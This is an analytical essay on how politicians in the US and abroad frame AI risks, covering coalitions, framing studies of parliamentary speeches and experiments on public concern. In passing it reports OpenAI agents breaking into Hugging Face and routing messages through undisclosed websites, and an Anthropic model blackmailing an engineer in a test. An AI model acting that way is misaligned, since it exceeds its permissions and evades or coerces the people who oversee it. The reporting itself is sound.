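The simplest way to join several dangers in one speech is to list them. When she announced the bill, Ocasio-Cortez named immigration agents who use AI to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and higher electricity bills. She said all of it had happened "because of the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI", according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A listener who doubts one item on a list may still be moved by the next. But the items may have little in common. Government surveillance is a different problem from a company overloading the grid, and a halt to construction would not stop the surveillance.

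A common culprit connects the dangers better. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," said Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump, in September. If the same few men cause unemployment, lonely children and the risk of extinction, weakening them would help with all three, but only partly. Thousands of small companies could still build unsafe systems, and a publicly owned laboratory could lose control of one. Politicians can also end up negotiating with the people they blame. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* that Sanders spent an hour with Sam Altman in June discussing public ownership of AI.

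Other politicians start with a harm that has already happened and warn of a larger one that may follow. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders in September that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' power "to wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they went on to demand a law on "frontier AI risks" in general. The hacking is a real event, but claims about larger risks need their own evidence. The senators asked for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, which would be useful even to someone who accepts only the danger of hacking.

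A politician can also promise that AI will bring benefits if government adds safeguards. Mark Kelly, the Arizona Democrat, said that AI could turn out in many ways and that guardrails were needed to make it "a win for the American people and workers", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Sanders has made similar concessions. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Sanders, at a press conference with union leaders, asked whether AI and robotics had "some positive things" and answered "Yeah". Acknowledging benefits makes a speaker harder to dismiss as an enemy of technology, but "guardrails" can mean anything from a voluntary guideline to a ban.

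Trump reverses the condition, making the benefits depend on government staying out of the way. In a September 14 social media post cited by Solender, he wrote that AI and data centers would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and compared it to his two impeachments, blaming the same opponents for all of them. He further supported light regulation by claiming that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Seven weeks later, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and new safety standards.

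Kelly and Trump could be describing the same future hospital or factory. They disagree about whether rules would make it more likely, and the answer depends on the rule. A test that catches a dangerous fault may save a product from a scandal, but if a permit takes three years to get, a company may build its factory abroad.

### The briefing and the assembly

In February Sanders had relied for authority largely on the people he was attacking, but he invited outsiders to a private Senate briefing on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators of both parties would hear for an hour from Hinton, from Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and from Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

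The briefing came the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten humanity's existence. Six research groups had also just reported that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten more websites than the company had disclosed. This gave senators who would not have attended a talk on hypothetical machines a recent event to ask about. But because the briefing was private, voters cannot tell which senators it persuaded, or of what.

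The day before, Sanders had spoken at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference that the Future of Life Institute organized. Bannon spoke after him. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Tegmark had been joking since the spring about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

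Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of technology billionaires. Bannon also shares some of Sanders's fear of catastrophe. Responsible Statecraft reported that he had called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind".

Other allies agree with Sanders for different reasons. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a self-described advocate of limited government and free markets agrees "completely" with Sanders that AI gets too little discussion. The writer worries about whether individuals will keep their sovereignty, and sees a conflict between citizens and "the systems built to control them", where Sanders would see one between workers and owners. Both could still vote to stop a data center, just as neighbors with different worries passed local restrictions in November.

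The Future of Life Institute made agreement easier by asking people to endorse general principles. Its declaration calls for human control, accountable companies and no dangerous concentration of power. Ben Cumming, who runs the institute's communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Bannon, Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were all "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed the declaration, but they could do so without deciding who would enforce it or what it would forbid.

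### Where the coalition could break

A moratorium can attract people who agree on nothing else, but an opponent can easily break up that coalition by satisfying one group at a time. Suppose 60 senators support a halt, the number that most Senate legislation needs, and 25 of them care mainly about electricity bills. If AI companies build their own power stations, those 25 may lose interest, which would leave only 35 supporters even though the other dangers had not changed.

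Organized labor could also split. A call center worker may welcome a halt that slows automation, while an electrician who wires data centers would lose work as soon as the halt began. The electrician could benefit from the bill's demand for union jobs later, when construction resumes.

The size of government is a harder problem for the conservatives. After the Senate briefing, Tegmark said he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The FDA approves drugs before companies may sell them, and the moratorium bill demands something similar. Someone who fears systems of control may not want a federal office to decide which AI models Americans can use. They might prefer a right to sue, or the "kill switch" that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want companies to build into their systems.

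Even a narrower agreement proved difficult in September. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it within a week. By September 29 the talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. The briefing and the assembly had both taken place between those dates, but two weeks of unusual public agreement about the danger had not produced an agreed text.

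Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China on stage. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party immediately and turn to domestic regulation afterwards. He called for "no chips" and no "free ride off American technology".

In the short run, Sanders and Bannon could support the same export rule. Sanders's moratorium bill would stop AI chip sales to China and nearly every other country, which is much of what Bannon asked for. But if China passed comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment, the bill would let American companies sell it chips again. Sanders would count that as a success, while Bannon would presumably want the ban to stay.

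## Which parties use which framing

Sanders and Bannon can share a stage, but across 33 national parliaments the radical left mostly calls AI a threat to workers, as Sanders does, while the radical right mostly calls it an opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg found this pattern in 5,317 speeches about AI and work, which they picked out of 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026.

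The countries include Germany, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United States. Chueri and Törnberg needed official records that separate one speech from the next, so the countries are not a random sample. Where a parliament has two chambers, they used floor debates in the lower one. That leaves out committee hearings and the US Senate, where Sanders, Warren and Hawley speak.

### How a language model sorted the speeches

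Only about one speech in 285 concerned AI and work, so a sample would have contained very few. Chueri and Törnberg first searched the records, in each language, for words about AI, automation and algorithms, and found 19,411 candidate speeches. They kept the search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later. The study would still miss a speech that used none of these words, such as one in which a minister praised "new software" in job centers.

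Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model then classified each candidate speech in its original language. It classed 3,076 speeches as directly about AI's effect on jobs, wages, skills or control at work, and 2,241 as more loosely related, for example through productivity. For each of these, it recorded whether the speaker saw a threat, an opportunity or both, and up to two of four kinds of remedy: enablement, training, compensation, and regulation and restriction (which ranges from giving workers a say over software to banning it).

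The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party or tell it what they expected to find. This made it less likely to label a speech as worried just because the speaker was a socialist, though many speeches reveal the speaker's party anyway.

To check the model, a human coder read 538 speeches and agreed with it 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. The model scored 0.89 on diagnoses and 0.88 on remedies, where 1 means it assigned exactly the same labels as the human. A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult. On these, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8% and the score for remedies to 0.83. Errors of this size could move a percentage by a few points but could hardly produce the large differences between parties.

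### Threat on the left, opportunity on the right

Chueri and Törnberg grouped parties into seven families and estimated how often each family's speakers saw a threat or an opportunity, counting only speeches with a clear diagnosis. They adjusted the estimates for country and year. A family's two estimates can add up to more than 100% because one speech can contain both diagnoses.

| Party family | Diagnosis of AI's effect on work | Main remedy |
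|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More threat than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and the radical right | Opportunity in 80% to 86%, threat in about a third | Enablement |

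The families differed much less in how often they raised the subject. All of them raised it rarely, although the share of speeches about AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.2% in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026.

The radical right's framing of AI is surprising because these parties have a reason to warn about it. Earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties describe a new issue in language they already use. Nationalist parties often talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind, but much less about workers' rights to inspect their employer's software.

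*New issue, old topics* (Goldmann and Weissenbach, 2025) found a similar division using party manifestos for the 2024 European elections from Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviews with members of the European Parliament. Parties on the left stressed regulation and AI's effects on society, while those on the right stressed economic opportunity. AI was not a prominent issue in the campaign, and parties broadly agreed on principles such as transparency.

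### What counts as regulation, and what counts as a threat

Enablement made up 55.2% of the remedies speakers mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. So far politicians have argued more about whether to speed AI up or restrain it than about how to support the people who lose out, perhaps because few people yet think they have lost out to AI. Scholars of automation had expected support to be the main subject of debate.

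The figure for compensation is small partly because of how the categories are defined. Chueri and Törnberg count a tax meant to discourage companies from replacing workers as regulation, so Sanders's robot tax would probably fall there, even if the money went to the unemployed. But their definition of compensation is otherwise broad, and they still found only 125 mentions, about 80 of them on income support and 45 on shorter working hours.

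They also used software to group short summaries of the speeches by topic. They tested these groups less carefully than the main categories, but the groups show how broad each category is. The largest topic within regulation was copyright and protection for media and creative work, at 36.1%. Another 23.7% concerned rules meant to be compatible with innovation, so restriction is a smaller part of the debate than regulation's 21.8% share of remedies suggests. Software that supervises workers accounted for 13.0% of regulation, or about 3% of all remedies, which is little more attention than the unemployed received.

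The threat category also combines different arguments. Lost jobs and income made up 53.1% of it, while falling behind in the AI economy made up 14.8%. A conservative who says that foreign rivals will take the country's jobs unless it adopts AI faster is using the promise framing, but the study counts this as a threat. Some of the threat talk on the right may therefore be an argument for faster adoption. None of the four threat topics concerns who owns AI, so the study provides little evidence about the inequality framing. It also excluded speeches about engineered viruses or loss of control unless they mentioned work.

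### Why diagnosis and remedy go together

Speakers who saw AI as a threat mostly asked for regulation, and those who saw it as an opportunity overwhelmingly asked for policies to enable it. This pattern also appeared within social democratic parties, so party family alone can't explain it. Social democrats' average position looks moderate, but it combines speeches in which they worry about workers and want rules with speeches in which they welcome modernization and want investment.

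Politicians may choose an AI policy first and then a framing that justifies it, so persuading them that AI is a threat may not make them support regulation. A legislator whose district hopes for a data center may want to vote for subsidies and talk about opportunity to justify that vote. One who depends on a trade union may want limits on AI at work and talk about threats to justify them.

Chueri and Törnberg describe their results as associations, since legislators may choose a diagnosis to fit a remedy they already favor. If 50 legislators wanted regulation because unions support them, 50 wanted subsidies because employers support them, and each chose the diagnosis that fit, diagnosis would predict remedy perfectly, even though changing a legislator's diagnosis would not change any votes. Following the same legislators over time would give better evidence. For example, it could show whether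 those whose districts suffer layoffs first change how they describe AI and then change what they ask for.

A party can also demand strict rules in a debate and then give them up in coalition talks, so the percentages measure what politicians say they want from government, not what governments do.

### Governing parties sound more hopeful

Members of governing parties were somewhat more likely to call AI an opportunity and to favor enablement, while opposition members more often called it a threat and favored regulation. The difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the difference between the left and the right. Governing and opposition members were about equally likely to favor training.

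Holding office could plausibly make a party more optimistic about AI. Ministers answer for economic growth, buy AI for public services and have to defend a national strategy, while the opposition gains from pointing out what could go wrong. But the comparison is between different parties, and those that win office may have been more optimistic to begin with. A better test would follow one party across a change of government. Britain's Labour Party, which took office in July 2024, is a possible case. Chueri and Törnberg cite a 2025 speech in which Labour acknowledged that AI would displace workers but emphasized free training for them.

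American state governments also emphasize benefits over risks in their official reports on AI, according to *Regulating AI* (2026). 83% of the states discussed benefits for government services, while 47% discussed risks. They mentioned no risks for agriculture. A report by a body that a legislature created to prepare for AI may lean toward benefits whichever party is in charge.

### When Democrats promised cures

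Among the 33 countries, the United States was one of those where speakers most strongly favored framing AI as an opportunity. Democrats also used this framing in 2023. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the chamber. She grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

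Senators sometimes repeated witnesses' claims without the qualifications. Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The Swedish mammography trial better supports another of his examples, screening X-rays.

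Leaders' belief that AI was unstoppable affected which remedies they thought worth discussing. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen," although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He was probably right about the politics, but a senator saying so also makes a pause a little less likely.

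Leach sees a contradiction between industry witnesses' claims that AI is inevitable and that it is so fragile that strict rules would stifle it. The third belief partly resolves this, because even if AI is certain to arrive somewhere, strict American rules could move it to another country. That argument needs evidence about where companies would go, and Leach is right that the hearings relied more on shared assumptions than on evidence.

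She attributes the shared beliefs to industry's influence, and her list of witnesses partly supports this. Of the 21 people who testified, she classes eight as representatives of the technology industry. Five more were academics, researchers or former employees with present or past ties to it. Others represented news publishers and broadcasters, but nobody represented a labor union. The imbalance is clear, but smaller than she implies when she writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry." She also writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, which doesn't match her list.

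A witness's employer is an imperfect guide to their framing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, valued AI that matched human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more, over 100 times the world's annual output, but he had also signed the open letter calling for a pause. Leach doesn't count how often each belief came up, and every senator she quotes is a Democrat. Her study therefore can't show which party relied on these beliefs more, but it does show that Democrats used the promise framing freely in 2023.

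### How the American parties moved apart

Early state laws on AI often had support from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that neither party yet owned the issue, so sponsors could present a bill as being about something like fair insurance prices and avoid issues the parties already fought over. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to those issues, lobbyists became better organized, and bills moved from studying AI to restricting it.

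Only about 2% of the legislators contacted for the survey answered it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies covered only laws that passed, which makes cooperation look easier than it was. But this account of cooperation fits what happened in Washington, where House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI in 2024, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations.

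By mid-2026 the parties had diverged on AI. Journalist Anusha Mathur gathered statements and bills from 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans in Congress for the NOTUS article *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. She classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view.

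Her categories measure attitudes, but the quotations she collected show the framings behind those attitudes. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, called AI "a national security issue, and a China issue". Tom McClintock, a California Republican, expected a leap in the quality of life and wanted as little government involvement as possible. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained about the concentration of wealth, the cost of data centers and what chatbots tell children. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, asked what she could say to constituents who were losing their jobs.

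Mathur asked every member whether she had classified them correctly, and many Democratic offices objected to being labeled "critical". She moved about a dozen Democrats out of that group. Without those changes, close to 70% of the Democrats would have counted as critical, nearly the same as the share of Republicans who were positive. The only Republican office to object wanted its member moved from "mixed" to "very positive". Democrats seem less comfortable with their party's position than Republicans are with theirs. Some Democrats also worry about China, and AI companies were spending heavily on the 2026 elections.

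### Who in Congress talks about catastrophe

Before 2026, politicians seldom led public debate about AI catastrophe. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion pieces in Sweden and found that concern about short-term risks grew after the release of ChatGPT, but there was little concern about long-term risks. Academics drove the debate more than politicians did.

In *What Washington says about AGI* (January 2026), Roe used one language model to collect what every member of Congress had said about AI and another to score it. The first model found no substantial statements from 151 members. Roe identified roughly 20 members of Congress who took the prospect of artificial general intelligence seriously, and listed ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders.

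Members of both parties therefore believed in very powerful AI, but their responses to it differed by party. Roe saw at least some concern about safety in nine of the ten Democrats and perhaps four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans mainly wanted to beat China. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off without AI, "but the cat's out of the bag". He accepted much of the catastrophe framing's diagnosis but still reached the promise framing's conclusion that the country has to race. The numbers are small, and language models can misclassify a politician's views, but the list suggests that politicians who are alarmed about AI do not necessarily support restraint.

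Ten months later, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. A language model graded the statements, then Amram checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House. Concern has probably grown, but the two counts measured different things, so they don't show by how much. In September, after two Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that growing numbers of lawmakers were calling for regulation.

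Many Republicans instead dismissed the warnings as an attempt by AI companies to make money, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). They distrusted the largest companies but trusted the technology, whereas Sanders distrusts both. Distrust of the same executives can therefore lead one politician to take a warning seriously and another to dismiss it.

### Republicans who worry

When a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics on April 16, 2026, the discussion did not follow the party averages. The bluntest question about catastrophe came from a Republican, Eli Crane of Arizona, who asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026).

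Other Republicans had different concerns. John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. This is also a fear of losing control, but the remedy would be a more obedient weapon, which would alarm many people who fear AI. William Timmons of South Carolina asked about fake pornographic images. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

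The Democrats also differed among themselves. Maxwell Frost of Florida hoped AI would cure diseases and help the economy, but did not trust Congress to write sensible rules before "the house is on fire". Dave Min of California feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress ignored AI's effects on his constituents. Mathur later classed Min as critical because of that remark, but moved him to the mixed group after he sent her a statement praising AI's "tremendous innovation". Remarks in small meetings may show what politicians are thinking, but Min's office evidently did not want this one treated as his position.

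Safety had also come up at a June 2025 House hearing meant to focus on beating China. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer. After the company's witness tried to reassure him, he said, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Nathaniel Moran of Texas, also a Republican, asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research. Most of the hearing was still about the race with China, and some Democrats also framed AI that way. Ritchie Torres of New York said that the first country to build superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else.

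Hawley goes further than Dunn or Moran, because he has broken with his party on both jobs and safety. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI. He called it "pretty modest" in an interview with Raw Story, but AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a physics institute's bill-tracking page, lists one Democratic cosponsor and no Republicans. On this bill at least, Hawley was not leading a Republican faction, though news coverage can make him look as if he does.

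Republican leaders have been more willing to discuss catastrophes that a human enemy might cause. Semafor reported in September that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was also working on Cruz and Klobuchar's bill about biological and nuclear threats. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics. The party usually favors strong defense and light regulation, so it can more easily support action against terrorists than limits on what companies may build.

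### What the parties tell voters

The division in Congress nearly disappeared in campaign ads about data centers. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) analyzed spending on ads that mentioned them in races for governor, the House and the Senate. From January to August, more than $22 million supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats. Both parties largely argued that data centers got too many tax breaks, raised electricity bills and needed reining in. Democrats ran 127 such ads and Republicans 67, so the average Republican ad had about twice as much funding. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that spending on ads about data centers had reached $173 million by the end of October.

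The Republican Party therefore praised AI in Washington while many of its candidates attacked data centers at home. The two positions are compatible, since a candidate can want America to lead in AI and also want technology companies to pay for their own electricity. But voters who saw only the ads would have struggled to tell which party favored AI more.

Democrats more often talked about the owners of AI. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found Democratic ads about those companies or AI in 136 races. From 2020 to 2024 it had found only two such ads. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that the most common theme linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. This is the closest thing to a count of inequality language in the campaign, but it is rough because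 an ad can be about electricity bills without objecting to anyone's wealth. The group also has a stake in the findings, since it wants Democrats to keep using the message.

One of these ads ran in Arizona against Eli Crane, who had asked in April whether the AI race might end in humanity's destruction. The ad linked him to Jeff Bezos and to "data center handouts".

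## How voters respond, and whether one danger crowds out another

Candidates who ran ads against data centers in 2026 bet that electricity bills would move more voters than warnings about extinction. But some critics of the catastrophe framing fear that such warnings are gripping enough to make people neglect the harms AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Harris made a milder version of the point, also in 2023, when she asked whether a ruined life was not existential too.

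### Concern, coverage and committee time

The crowding-out claim is that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. "Attention" can refer to public concern, media space or lawmakers' time, which gives three separate claims:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs than they otherwise would.
- Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms instead of adding to them.
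- Hearings, staff and bills devoted to catastrophe leave fewer for present harms.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a senator might drop a facial recognition bill to work on bioweapons even though voters still cared about facial recognition as much as before.

It also isn't obvious how talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not reduce attention to problems such as biased software. The paper finds a complaint about technology executives more plausible, because those who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract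 lawmakers.

### What reading about extinction did to other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such narratives reduce public concern about immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the May experiment were half British and half American, and those in the other two were all American.

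Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

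| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures in the last three rows is negative, so there is little sign that extinction crowds out other worries. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. About three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% standard by luck alone, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After this adjustment, the two increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm were still significant, while the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance.

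That fall is the study's best evidence for crowding out, but it did not recur three weeks later in a larger sample. Based on the June figures, any true fall is unlikely to be more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In June, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The experiments have two limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real coverage lasts for months. They could also give every danger a 10, while editors and legislators have to choose because front pages and hearing schedules have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. Hoes was similarly careful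 in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

### Where attention is scarce

Suppose a newspaper prints ten stories about AI a week, two about extinction and eight about present harms. If a dramatic warning raises the number about extinction to five and the total stays at ten, stories about present harms fall to five, and the warning has crowded them out. But the warning might also make editors more interested in AI generally, so that they print fifteen stories, five about extinction and ten about present harms. Readers would then get more stories about present harms, even though the share of such stories fell from 80% to 67%. A critic who counted only shares would wrongly conclude that the warning had crowded them out.

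Search data give a rough idea of what interests the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk, and barely changed around the Bletchley summit that November. A smaller peak came in August 2025, amid news that a 16-year-old Californian had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more sharply at that time, and searches for "AI regulation" rose from close to zero. In this case, news of a present harm seems to have made some people more interested in the risk of extinction, though one coincidence in search traffic is weak evidence.

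Crowding out is most plausible in legislatures. If a subcommittee has time for six hearings on AI and gives two to bioweapons, four are left for everything else. But alarmed politicians can also find more time, as senators did when they met for a private briefing on AI in September 2026. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one concern about AI generally strengthens another. This is easiest to believe where one remedy covers several dangers, since an office that tests models before release can check them for bias as well as for knowledge of viruses. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and budgets before and after a burst of warnings, since asking voters how worried they are can't settle it.

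### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and his colleagues also asked people to choose between dangers. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random. The participant picked the message most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

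Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, while weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

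These results suggest that when dangers compete, people respond more to the nearer ones, which is the reverse of what *Nature*'s editors feared. But the method only ranks messages against one another. If a message about jobs would get 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 10%, the extinction message would lose most comparisons but still be worth sending. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but a ranking can't show that.

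Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so a single badly received line about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about neutral. Even the success of the jobs messages may not mean much for politics, because people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely linked the danger with political action.

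The paper is meant to mobilize the public. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and they take the danger of extinction seriously themselves. They hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to pre-release testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. They ran their test nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a speaker who warned about loss of control had much less evidence to cite at the time.

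### A break-in instead of a warning

The research firm Engagious tested messages in two rounds, one before and one after the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in came to light. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

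In its July script, the firm cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure. Conservatives who heard Sanders cite experts and executives in December might have found the July break-in more persuasive.

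The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the groups were small. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a claim that AI is dehumanizing replaced one that AI makes people dumber. Either change could have helped.

Participants of both ideologies responded well to a script that began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to the break-in, and only then raised future catastrophes. The speaker used familiar dangers to get listeners to consider an unfamiliar one, so here too the worries reinforced each other. But in the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including federal testing and a kill switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A politician who wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction.

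The promise framing did badly in the same groups. Participants doubted claims about rapidly improving health and food production and did not believe AI would solve its own energy problem. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 32% of surveyed voters agreed and 31% disagreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilization has created and that spreading it is a moral duty.

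Voters doubt promises about jobs more than promises about medicine. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 26% of Americans trusted leaders who say AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 67% distrusted them. Vance gave much the same assurance in Paris. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 60% of Americans thought it likely that AI would help with problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. In the same poll, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. These figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have thought both likely.

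### Why news about automation changes few minds

Before ChatGPT, several researchers tested whether the threat of automation would change what people want from government, and found that it mostly did not. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments, and the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that raising awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for preparing workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs.

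Karen Jeffrey's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) describes an experiment in which people who learned that their own jobs were vulnerable did not want more redistribution, and some wanted less. But when Jeffrey also presented the argument that the rich gain from automation at workers' expense, support rose for several redistributive policies, especially among more educated people. Her findings don't contradict Zhang's, because in both cases news of a threat was not enough on its own. In Entman's terms, Jeffrey added a moral judgment, which a forecast of job losses lacks.

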